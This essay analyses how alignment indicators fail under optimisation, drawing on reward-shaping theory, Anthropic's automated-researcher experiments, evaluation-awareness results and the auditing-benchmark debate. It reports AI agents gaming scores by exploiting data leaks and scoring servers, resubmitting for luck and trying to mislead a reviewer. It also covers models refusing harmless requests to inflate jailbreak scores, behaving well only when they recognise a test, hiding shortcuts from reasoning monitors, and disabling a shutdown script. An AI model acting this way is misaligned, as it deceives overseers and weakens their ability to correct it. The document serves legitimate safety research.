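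Imagine researchers working on a deception detector. Having no working detector has a potential of 0, a detector that passes the laboratory's own tests has 1, and one that also withstands attacks has 2. Then a new model defeats the detector and the researchers start again. With γ = 1, the credit for one cycle is:

| Step | Losses charged back | Credit for gains only |
|---|---|---|
| Build a detector that passes the tests (0 → 1) | +1 | +1 |
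| Make it withstand attacks (1 → 2) | +1 | +1 |
| A new model defeats it (2 → 0) | −2 | 0 |
| Whole cycle | 0 | +2 |

If solving the whole problem earns 10 points once, researchers who get credit only for gains can earn more by repeating a cycle of gains and losses six times. Subtracting credit for losses removes this incentive, even with discounting. With γ = 0.9, the three credits in the cycle are 0.9, 0.8 and −2, and their discounted sum is 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.81 × 2 = 0.

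Over any path of T steps, the intermediate potentials cancel, and the total extra reward is

γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(first state)

The first state is the same whatever the learner does, so only the final state can distort its choices. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step cancels the credit from the step before, and that the final state must have a potential of zero because no later step can cancel its credit. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that, with that potential set to zero, all attempts that end without reaching the goal receive the same total.

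A misleading potential may slow learning, but it doesn't change which strategy is best. Wiewiora proves that, for common learning methods, the credit has the same effect as giving the learner Φ as its first guess about each state's value, which it then corrects through experience.

Research programmes break several of the assumptions behind this guarantee:

- *A true reward.* The theorem adds credit to a reward for the real goal. In alignment, the indicator often replaces that reward, because nobody can observe whether the target has been reached. Experience then has nothing with which to correct a bad first guess.
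- *Charging back.* Funders and journals rarely withdraw credit when a later model defeats a published method. The researcher who earned it may also have changed jobs, whereas the theorem concerns a single learner who both earns the credit and repays it.
- *The ending.* *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) shows that the guarantee fails if the process stops at a fixed time in a state with leftover potential. A team whose grant ends just after a good result keeps its credit.
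- *Patience.* The theorem concerns the best strategy over the long run. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) points out that many learning methods respond to the reward at each step, so balanced credit can still mislead them early on. Researchers who need their next grant may behave in the same way.

### Who is trying to raise the indicator?

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish the party that uses a measure from agents that respond to it. Three parties may try to raise an alignment indicator, and the likely failures depend on which one does.

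*Researchers and institutions* choose which methods to develop, publish and fund. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use science as an example, where institutions count citations because a good scientist is so hard to define. The social scientist Donald Campbell warned that the more people rely on a number for social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. But researchers usually know what an indicator is for, so they can notice an absurd result and reject it. They also try relatively few methods, which limits how strongly they can select for the indicator.

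Automated researchers can try far more training methods than human researchers can. Suppose again that one method in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the test. A human team that tries 20 methods has about a 2% chance of trying one that does. AI agents that try 20,000 will try about 20 that do, and one of those will probably get the highest score. This can happen even if the agents have no bad intentions. An indicator's good record with human researchers is therefore weak evidence that it will work with AI agents like those Wen and colleagues assigned to raise PGR.

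*The model being measured* can raise its own score. Even if the model has no aims of its own, training may push it towards whatever the indicator rewards, such as long answers when a reward model favours them. A more capable model might work out what its testers want to see. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, about leading models that exploited visible test cases or the testing software instead of doing the task. They treat these cases as examples, not as evidence of how often this happens. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate deliberately, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

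More data and repeated tests reduce the effect of noise, but they don't help if a model detects every test. The model being tested can also be a researcher that chooses tests. Under the Superalignment plan, an automated researcher would help choose the methods and tests for aligning later models, and its developers would use similar indicators to decide whether to trust it.

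## What has happened when alignment indicators were optimised?

In 2026 researchers at Anthropic twice gave teams of AI agents an alignment indicator and let them spend days trying to raise it. The agents made far more attempts than a human team could, so these are the best available experiments on what hard optimisation does to such indicators. Both teams made large gains. Researchers can check how much of a gain is real with a *held-out test*, which they never show to whoever is optimising the indicator. Held-out tests exposed some false gains, but they are much less useful when the model being measured behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested.

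### Nine agents and one number

In April 2026 Wen and colleagues set nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to work on raising a score called performance gap recovered (PGR). PGR measures how much of the performance gap between a weak teacher and a properly trained strong model closes when the strong model learns from the teacher's labels instead. The agents trained models to predict which of two chatbot responses people preferred. Each agent could run experiments, read the others' findings on a shared forum and submit predictions to a server that returned a PGR score.

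Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, which took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000. The researchers had given each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and scored a little under three times as high as the researchers had.

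The 0.97 is probably due in some part to luck. The agents could submit as many predictions as they liked, so they were using the test data to choose between methods. In an extreme case, an agent trained many copies of a model, kept the luckiest one, used it to train the next generation and repeated the process.

Results on other tasks are therefore more informative. Wen and colleagues applied two methods that the agents had found on the chat data to judging maths solutions and computer code. They could adjust the settings but not the methods. According to *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, the best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, which was still double the human baseline. Luck on the chat data can't explain those scores. The second method scored 0.75 on maths but made performance on code worse. It relied heavily on the strong model's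 guesses before training, which were much poorer for code.

The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training system. This method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, then combines the label with the strong model's own preference to produce a better label. It raised the score on held-out data by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues think the strong model's measured preferences were too weak to correct many labels. They had tried only one simple way of asking the model for those preferences.

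This trial provides little evidence about the method that reached 0.97. Anthropic's summary says the trial used the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues' technical account identifies it as a different method, which had scored 0.78 on the chat task. One failed trial is also weak evidence that such methods can't work in production. Still, nobody has shown that the gain from 0.23 to 0.97 makes any difference to a model that people use.

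### How the agents gamed PGR

The agents also raised PGR in ways that had nothing to do with learning from a weak teacher. Some exploited accidental patterns in the data that revealed the answers. Others used the scoring server's replies to work out some of the correct labels, or found a way to check answers directly and ignored the teacher. Methods like these can score close to 1 without showing anything about how a weak overseer could supervise a strong model.

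Wen and colleagues had tried to prevent this by removing the labels from the agents' computers and balancing the coding data so that a problem's difficulty wouldn't reveal the answer. They didn't predict the tricks the agents found, and when they patched one, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, such as ten over hundreds of hours. Anthropic detected and disqualified the gamed entries. The agents developed their methods on the chat data because it was harder to game.

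Wen and colleagues had a second set of test questions for each task, deliberately made different from the training questions. For maths, these came from a well-known competition, and for code they were harder problems. Methods that exploited patterns in the maths and coding data still did well on these questions, presumably because the questions contained the same patterns. The researchers therefore recommend trying methods on entirely new datasets, as they did when they applied the chat methods to maths and code.

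### Ten failures with several tests each

Four months later, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, built more of these precautions into the search. They chose ten alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy, that already had benchmarks. For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 searched for up to 48 hours for ways to train a small open model out of the behaviour. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

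The agents had three to five benchmarks to improve for each failure. The jailbreak benchmarks, for example, disguised harmful requests in three different ways. On each benchmark, the score was the *closed fraction*:

closed fraction = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

If a model resists the pressure to lie in 40% of cases before training and 70% after, training has closed 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5 of the gap to a perfect score of 1. This measure is similar to PGR, but its upper limit is a perfect score instead of the performance of a well-trained model, so it may be impossible to close 100% of the gap.

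An agent's overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, and was zero if the agent failed to improve on any one benchmark. An agent therefore couldn't do well by perfecting the easy benchmarks and neglecting a hard one.

Chen and colleagues added several safeguards:

- *Review of the code.* Another copy of Opus 4.8 read each method's code before it ran. It rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
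- *Capability checks.* A method failed if it clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, maths or ability to follow instructions.
- *A hidden benchmark.* Each failure had one benchmark that the agents never saw, on a part of the computer that they couldn't read.
- *An independent audit.* In Petri, an automated auditing tool, an AI model invents new scenarios to provoke the failure and a judge rates the result from 1 (safe) to 10.

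An earlier version of the paper, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gives the best score for each failure.

| Failure | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 26% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% |
| Making claims that a source doesn't support | 40% |
| Seeking power | 41% |
| Violating privacy | 57% |
| Social bias | 60% |
| Complying with jailbreaks | 67% |
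| Obeying instructions hidden in data (prompt injection) | 79% |
| Deception | 82% |
| Exploiting a flawed measure of success (reward hacking) | 96% |

For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, which the agents could not see. The improvement carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large, and the audits found less of the bad behaviour in almost every comparison. Chen and colleagues had used the hidden benchmark to decide which of the leading methods to audit, so the audit was the only test that had played no part in choosing a method. Its agreement with the benchmarks is therefore the best evidence that the models really changed.

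However, the hidden benchmarks were fairly similar to the visible ones. Chen and colleagues treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction as different failures with different causes, and they tested only lying under pressure. For power seeking, the hidden benchmark consisted of new games from the same collection. Success on these tests shows that a fix works in new situations where the same failure arises, but not that the model has become honest in general.

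### Optimising a single benchmark

Chen and colleagues repeated the prompt injection search with only one benchmark to test whether the variety of benchmarks mattered. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two benchmarks the agents hadn't seen, it closed −11.9% and 2.0% of the gap, making the model worse on the first and barely changing it on the second.

Chen and colleagues then tried the same thing with jailbreaks on a larger scale. Three teams of eight agents each worked on a different benchmark. The typical agent's best method closed 69.3% of the gap on its benchmark in the first team, 24.2% in the second and 79.2% in the third. When they tested each team's winner on three benchmarks it hadn't optimised, the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1. A laboratory that published only the optimised score could have reported a large advance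 in safety that didn't exist.

A model can also do well on jailbreak benchmarks by refusing nearly everything. In these runs, the researchers checked whether the models still answered harmless requests. On two of the three benchmarks, methods that failed this check scored far higher than methods that passed. On one, the failing methods closed 80.1% of the gap and the passing methods closed 28.6%. On the other, the figures were 95.2% and 43.1%. One model that failed the check answered only 6% of harmless requests, when the minimum was 58%.

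Even with several benchmarks, the last part of a gain may be worth little. For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different parts of the ranking:

| Method | Audit score for deception | Audit score for prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

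Lower scores are safer. The middling methods achieved nearly all the improvement, and on deception the top-ranked method did no better than the middling one. The benchmarks were therefore good at separating poor methods from decent ones but much less useful for ranking the best, as the theory of noisy indicators predicts. At the bottom of the ranking, a method with a small positive score on the deception benchmarks made the model do worse in the audit than it did with no training.

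Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each failure, so they can't say why the gains flatten. The benchmarks may provide no more useful information, the small models may be close to their limit, or the audit score may still be improving too slowly to notice. They found no clear decline like the one Gao and colleagues measured when optimising against a reward model, but the search may have been too short to produce one.

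### Agents also optimise against the safeguards

In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues used the audit itself as the indicator. Twelve agents spent a week training GLM-4-32B, a much larger open model, to avoid ten kinds of misbehaviour, and another twelve did the same with Qwen2.5-72B. The researchers expected the agents to find ways of raising the score without improving behaviour, so they rejected any model that talked nonsense (which a judge would rate as harmless), refused more harmless requests than before, showed more signs of recognising a test, or became clearly worse on any of the ten.

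The refusal check made the most difference. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring accepted method got 21.6 out of 100, while the highest-scoring rejected one got 48.0. Without that check, the agents would have reported more than twice as much progress. It was at least part of the reason for 69 of 73 rejections. On the larger model, the highest accepted score was 38.7 and the highest rejected score was 54.4, from a model that refused too much and had become worse at school arithmetic.

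The winning methods only just passed. On the larger model, the winner cleared the limit on refusals by 0.001 on a ten-point scale. We should expect this from a strong search, because methods that do as much damage as the limit allows can score higher than methods that do less. Passing a check with a generous limit therefore gives false reassurance, since the agents will tend to find methods that end up near the limit.

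The capability checks in the main experiment were weak because they rejected a method only if the damage was too large to be chance. With 200 or 300 questions per test, that meant a fall of roughly 11 to 13 percentage points. Instruction-following fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The method for reward hacking also lowered maths scores by 10 points. The earlier version of the paper described the methods as preserving general capability, and the later one changed this to "largely preserving". Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their check can rule out a collapse but can't show that a model is as capable as before.

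### Cheating, and the comparison with people

After each run, Opus 4.8 read the agents' records, including their written reasoning, to look for cheating. It flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%). In 26 cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. Ten cases involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and eight involved attempts to mislead the reviewer. Some cases belonged to more than one category. None of the flagged methods became a reported result, though a lucky resubmission of a good method reached the top three for the failure it targeted.

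The 2.4% figure includes only cheating that the monitor detected. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of it, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning. But the monitor was the same model as the agents, so they may share blind spots. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a model that pursued high scores more strongly might tamper with the scoring or select favourable runs.

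They also asked 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety to propose training methods for seven of the failures. Each person had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do it. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

This comparison favours the agents in several ways. The agents could test an idea, see its score and try again, but the people couldn't. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so it includes more luck. A method scores zero if even one benchmark fails to improve, and someone who never sees a score can't correct that. This may help explain why, on three of the failures, no human idea both passed the capability checks and scored above zero. Some headline figures also compare the agents' winning methods with the average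 human proposal. On deception, the winning methods closed 85% of the gap on average, while the average human proposal closed 20%. Anthropic describes a much smaller difference between the best proposal on each side, with Claude's performing 20% better.

Chen and colleagues therefore present the result as support for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods. The experiment supports this arrangement better than it supports replacing alignment researchers. The choice of benchmarks also determined whether the gains were real.

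In the experiment closest to the Superalignment plan, an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than the agent. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, had closed 72%. The agent's best method needed only about 2,400 training examples. However, the 65% comes from the kind of audit that guided the agent's search, and that audit covers only ten failures. The full training may have achieved things that the audit doesn't measure.

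Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their methods apply only to failures that people can already measure, and that they didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. They expect slower progress on failures that appear only when an agent works for days, because each attempt will take much longer to test.

### When the model recognises the test

In all these experiments, human or AI researchers try to raise a model's score. The model can also affect its own score through *evaluation awareness*, its recognition that it is being tested. The most detailed evidence comes from the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report Anthropic published with that model in 2025.

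In one test, Anthropic gave its models 100 invented scenarios in which they could misbehave in their own interest, for example by deleting evidence before an inspection. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of them, and its successor, Sonnet 4.5, misbehaved in none. But more than 80% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 also remarked that the situation looked like a test.

To find out whether this recognition mattered, Anthropic's researchers looked for directions in the model's activations that might represent it. Ten were features from a sparse autoencoder, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". They found four more by comparing activations on pairs of prompts, such as one that described a scenario as fictional and one that described it as real. They then pushed the activations against these directions while the model responded.

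Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. With the most effective ones, it misbehaved in 8% or 9% of the scenarios, and with most of the others, in between zero and 5%. As a control, the researchers pushed equally hard along ten random features, and the model never misbehaved, so the misbehaviour doesn't come from just any disturbance to the model.

The estimate of the real improvement over Sonnet 4 depends on which of these figures one uses. At 8% or 9%, recognition of the test could account for most of the fall from 11%, and with only 100 scenarios, the remaining difference could be chance. At 5% or less, more than half of the improvement remains. The highest figure is the largest of 14 results, so it probably overstates the effect. But suppressing one direction may leave some of the model's awareness intact.

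Other tests gave more reassuring results:

| Test | How often Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test | Misbehaviour | Misbehaviour with awareness suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunities to misbehave (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9% |
| Sabotaging research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | A few per cent at most |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Sonnet 4 had sabotaged research in over 40% of cases, so most of the improvement on that test remained when evaluation awareness was suppressed. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depends partly on this awareness but that the model is also better behaved than its predecessors. Suppressing awareness had a larger effect on an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, which supports this conclusion because it suggests that some of the later training improved the model's behaviour in other ways.

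The model may not have been deceiving anyone, as Anthropic suggests that recognising a test might remind it of its ethical principles. The suppression might also have damaged its reasoning. In one case, the altered model deleted incriminating files without discussing the decision, which is unusual when a model misbehaves without such interference. Whichever explanation is right, the original 0% was too optimistic an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in a similar situation that didn't look like a test.

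It is also unclear whether the case is an example of Goodhart's law. The researchers found that the relevant features became more active on such tests as training went on, while the model's behaviour on the tests improved. This is consistent with training having rewarded awareness of being tested, but a model might also get better at recognising tests because it gets better at recognising most things.

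The programmer Simon Willison quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, in which the company withheld its full results on scenarios involving blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. It did so because the model had often said that it was in a test, and Anthropic didn't trust its behaviour there to represent what it would do in a real emergency. The newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025) reports that deliberative alignment, which trains models to reason about written safety rules before they act, substantially reduced scheming, but that part of the improvement reflected the models' awareness that they were being tested.

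Newer models haven't made this easier. In October 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz's review *Gemini 4 Argon* reported that evaluation awareness was much higher in Google's new model, and that there was evidence both for and against it affecting the results. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of whether the model could help someone build weapons of mass destruction. A model that deliberately underperformed on that kind of test would look less capable and therefore safer.

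### When the model stops mentioning what it does

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to find misbehaviour that the answer doesn't reveal. Another indicator is therefore how often a model openly considers taking a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. Training could lower this number without improving the model's behaviour.

Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 30 of 100 tasks and mentions it in its reasoning in 20 of those 30. Developers then penalise every mention, and afterwards the model still takes 30 shortcuts but mentions only 5. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would see a 75% improvement, although hidden shortcuts had risen from 10 to 25. The penalty would also have made the reasoning less useful for detecting shortcuts.

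If training penalises the model only for writing about shortcuts, it gets the same reward for leaving them out of its reasoning as for not taking them, so it could learn to hide them without planning to deceive anyone. Mowshowitz reports that Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning is readable by default, but that the model can often defeat monitoring of it when it has an incentive to, though it then performs somewhat worse on hard tasks.

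This possibility also affects the other experiments. Chen and colleagues relied on their agents' written reasoning to detect cheating, so the 2.4% figure would mean much less if the agents were trained to keep suspicious remarks out of that reasoning. They also relied on what the model wrote to check for evaluation awareness. In Anthropic's file-deletion scenario, Sonnet 4.5 never mentioned a test, yet suppressing an internal direction related to testing changed what it did.

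### Which false gains can a held-out test expose?

A held-out test works when whatever raised the score is specific to the original test. In several of these cases it wasn't:

| False gain | What exposed it | Would another hidden benchmark of the same kind help? |
|---|---|---|
| A method that works on only one benchmark | Other benchmarks for the same failure | Yes |
| A shortcut in the data | Inspecting the method | Only if the new data lacks the same pattern |
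| Refusing almost every request | Counting refusals of harmless requests | No, it would reward the refusals again |
| Good behaviour that depends on recognising a test | Suppressing that recognition inside the model | No, if the model recognises the new test too |

Using several different benchmarks was the easiest effective safeguard, since a trick that works on one often fails on the others. It can't help with behaviour that all the benchmarks provoke equally. A model that behaves well whenever it detects a test could pass fifty benchmarks, and the fifty results would provide little more evidence than one, which is again the problem of correlated evidence.

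More realistic tests would weaken the correlation, and Anthropic calls for them in the Sonnet 4.5 system card. Developers can also look for evidence that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation, as the researchers did when they altered its activations. That result was informative partly because, as far as the system card shows, the method had not been used to choose between versions of the model. If developers began to select models whose behaviour stayed good under suppression, they might get safer models, or models that represent tests in ways the researchers' 14 directions miss.

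Held-out tests can miss rare failures because they contain too few questions. The benchmarks in the August study averaged about 200 questions each. If a model does something disastrous once in 10,000 similar situations, a test of that size has about a 2% chance of catching it, and five such tests together have less than a 10% chance. A company whose model handles millions of requests a day would see the failure within hours. Chen and colleagues suggest developing ways to estimate very small risks without waiting for the failure to occur, and training models to forecast which new failures the next generation will have. Either approach would give agents something to optimise where no benchmark exists, but would need its own held-out tests.

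## Should researchers steer by indicators or by judgement?

Held-out tests can expose some false gains on an alignment indicator, but researchers disagree about whether to organise their work around indicators at all. The alternative is to rely on judgement, with researchers pursuing the questions they think matter and other experts deciding whether the answers are good.

The clearest record of this dispute is an online exchange from August 2025. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Sam Marks of Anthropic contrasts alignment with "numbers-go-up" fields, where everyone agrees that work which improves a particular number is probably progress (Marks, 2025). For example, people who design model architectures try to lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and people who design reinforcement learning algorithms try to raise the average reward. Alignment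 researchers have no such number. As a result, he writes, newcomers don't know what to work on, and a few prominent people set the field's direction even though they disagree with one another.

Marks proposes a progress metric for *alignment auditing*, the part of the field that investigates models for hidden or unintended behaviour. The metric is AI auditors' success rate at finding flaws that other researchers have planted in test models, and auditing researchers would build tools to raise it. His many caveats include that the field had only one good test of open-ended auditing when he wrote, and that the tests would have to change as AI changes. He claims that this is the right kind of metric, and that knowing what kind to use already helps.

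### How an auditing game works

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and a second team tries to find the flaw without being told what it is. The first team knows the flaw, so it can score the second team's findings. Researchers call the flawed model a *model organism*, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people.

Marks's one good test came from a 2025 study he had worked on, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The researchers gave a model the goal of doing whatever reward models rate highly, which resembles a flaw that ordinary training might produce. The model could state this goal but avoided doing so, and it misbehaved in ways that nobody had directly trained into it. Three of the four human teams that investigated it found the hidden goal.

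Marks himself lists the test's weaknesses. Some of the training documents more or less explained the goal, so an auditor who found one understood most of it. Interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind later made a similar complaint, that some of the successful methods amounted to a sophisticated search of the training data. The model was also odd in ways unrelated to its goal. Building it took 8 to 12 months of one person's full-time work, although Marks thought he could now make another in 1.5 to 3 months.

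A human team can play each game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer, but AI agents can start afresh every time. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, which Anthropic published shortly before Marks's post, an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools solved the same game in 13% of its runs. It tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

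Marks thought the most important part was that the researchers could repeat the game with different tools and see which ones helped. Interpretability tools and a flexible search of the training data helped most. He thought this might be the strongest evidence so far that interpretability was becoming useful for alignment.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

One game can't support a general ranking of tools, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 test models for *AuditBench* from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model made by Meta. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They trained each behaviour into some models with example conversations and into others with invented documents describing it. Many of the models admitted their behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to, again in two ways.

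An agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
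| Starting the model's answer for it, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Any of these three techniques without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Conversations from Petri, the automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Pushing the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The techniques became useful only when a helper model generated varied prompts for them. Some other tools produced relevant evidence that the agent failed to use, because it rarely called the tool, couldn't distinguish the evidence from noise or didn't turn it into a hypothesis. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap*. It complicates Marks's proposal, because a low score can result from a poor tool or from an agent that uses a good tool badly. The ranking of the tools might also change with a more capable agent.

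The scoring is also lenient. The agent can assume that the model has a planted behaviour, and it loses no credit for nine wrong guesses. An auditor in a real company wouldn't know whether there was anything to find, and somebody would have to follow up each false alarm. A fuller metric would include some models with no planted flaw and subtract credit for reporting one in them.

### Do the test models resemble the dangerous ones?

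Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, called Marks's proposal pretty reasonable but doubted that the test models would be similar enough to the systems he fears most. Current models are bad at hiding secret aims, so an auditor can often find those aims just by trying many prompts. Greenblatt doesn't expect that to work on the most dangerous systems. He also worries that a tool might help an AI auditor a lot because the AI is limited, yet hardly help a human auditor, who could get the same result by working harder.

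The AuditBench results give some support to his first worry. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in more than 80% of its runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents. Its overall success rate was 58%, which implies a rate of only a little over 30% on models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations. Interpretability tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models but made almost no difference on a harder group. On the models trained hardest not to confess, tools that had helped elsewhere often made the agent do worse. A ranking of tools based on easy models could therefore mislead a company facing a model that hides its aims well.

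*How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a similar dependence in models for clinical tasks with a planted bias about race, gender or age. Auditors found racial bias most often and age bias least often. Auditors with only chat tools found the bias more often in models that mentioned it more often (a correlation of 0.79). A researcher who builds a test model that often mentions its bias will therefore get a high success rate without having improved the tools.

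The tools can also have blind spots. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Raffaello Fornasiere and colleagues built oracles from two models with planted fixations, one on Italian food and the other on military submarines. Each oracle was poor at detecting its own fixation but detected the other. Researchers running a test can avoid this problem by building the oracle from a model they know doesn't have the flaw, but a company that builds one from its newest model may give the oracle the same flaw it is trying to find.

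Marks anticipated part of this problem. He wrote that testing only on planted flaws would carry a huge risk of producing techniques that work only on model organisms, and he asked for tests on flaws that arise on their own. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built such a test in *Would This Change Your Answer?*. Their system finds unexpected behaviour in language models and explains it by editing the prompt and seeing what changes. They then had AI agents predict the results of these edits. Agents with tools that read the model's activations predicted no better than agents that only read the transcript.

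Fabien Roger instead concluded from the difficulty of building good test models that most of the value lies in building them. He expects a given method to find the flaw in a given model nearly always or nearly never. On that view, researchers should look for models that defeat every existing method, then for a technique that obviously works on them. A tool that raises an agent's success rate from 50% to 60% is of little interest. He says progress in AI capabilities is different because it often comes from combining many small improvements, and a gain on one benchmark usually comes with gains on others.

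Marks agreed that building the models was the hard part, but he took small changes in the success rate more seriously than Roger did. AuditBench provides evidence for both views. Using only chat, the agent found the behaviour labelled "animal welfare" in 60 of 64 runs but a habit of deferring to users in only 17. Using Petri's conversations, it found them in 37 and 41 runs respectively. These results don't quite fit the all-or-nothing pattern Roger expects. But the better tool differed between the two behaviours, so an average over 14 behaviours depends on which 14 the designers chose. Publishing the success rate for each behaviour would be less simple than publishing a single number, but it would tell researchers much more about what to fix.

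### Can anyone specify a breakthrough in advance?

Richard Ngo called numbers-go-up science an oxymoron, because great scientific advances introduce new concepts that can't be scored on a scale designed for the old ones. He argued that before Darwin, working out which open problems in biology a theory of evolution would solve would have been about as hard as discovering the theory. Similarly, if physicists had adopted a progress metric after Galileo, they would have had no idea which numbers to raise.

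Ngo also thinks alignment is the wrong field for this approach because of how the problem arose. Machine learning advanced by improving scores instead of explaining how artificial minds work, and alignment researchers are supposed to provide the missing explanation. He wants junior researchers to try to understand misalignment better than anyone else, and fears that, given a metric, they would optimise somebody else's proxy instead. He thinks bad metrics are worse than none because they mislead people. He even regards some of the symptoms Marks complains about as healthy. For example, he thinks newcomers should be unsure what to work on because the field is confusing.

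Marks replied that solving a problem nobody else can solve is a good way to show that an insight is real. His example was the physicists who in 1945 built a bomb with a far bigger explosion per gram than earlier physicists would have believed possible. He agreed that bad metrics are worse than none and said the same about badly chosen problems. He was defending a specific metric that he had arrived at after a lot of technical work, not asking people to invent metrics in general, and he asked for objections to that one.

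Ngo gave none in the exchange, and most of his argument would count equally against setting researchers any concrete problem. Greenblatt and Roger came closer to what Marks had asked for. The historical examples are also hard to weigh, because they come from people whose judgement turned out to be good and leave out researchers who followed their own curiosity for thirty years and found nothing.

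But the bomb is a poor example of steering by a metric. The physicists already had their theory, and the explosion confirmed it. The example doesn't show that they would have found the theory sooner by trying to raise the explosive force per gram. Marks needs cases where a metric changed what researchers did next, and the later auditing studies come closer to providing one. In 2025 interpretability tools looked like some of the best aids an auditor could have. In 2026 AuditBench found them weaker than clever prompting, and Karvonen and colleagues found no benefit on their different task. Researchers who had worked on these tools for years, some of them Marks's own colleagues, learned of these weaknesses through a metric he had promoted. They might have taken much longer to discover them by judgement alone. This doesn't answer Ngo's deeper point, because a test that ranks existing tools may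 not help anyone think of a new kind.

### Google DeepMind's middle position

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers proposed a compromise. They had spent much of the previous year lowering the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders without learning whether the autoencoders were useful. Under their proposal, a researcher first picks a stepping-stone goal, which the team calls a North Star, such as being able to find evidence that a model is scheming. She then picks a *proxy task*, an objective task she can attempt on today's models. A proxy task is good if success would change her mind about how close she is to the stepping stone, and lowering reconstruction error did not meet that standard.

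A proxy task can be a single prediction that might turn out to be wrong, rather than a benchmark. In the team's example, a model was solving maths problems when it learned that it would soon be shut down. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation. After reading the model's reasoning, the researchers suspected that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and let itself be shut down. They predicted that a clearer instruction would fix the behaviour. When they told the model that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied. (Another group later found that some OpenAI coding models occasionally still resisted.) The result was good evidence for confusion over self-preservation, even though it didn't raise any running score.

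Researchers who don't yet know what task they need may explore for a limited time. The team aims to find out within about two weeks whether a direction is promising, but allows longer for work that is slow by nature. Anyone who reaches the limit without a task that could validate the work should extend the limit at most once, and should preferably discuss the decision with someone outside the project.

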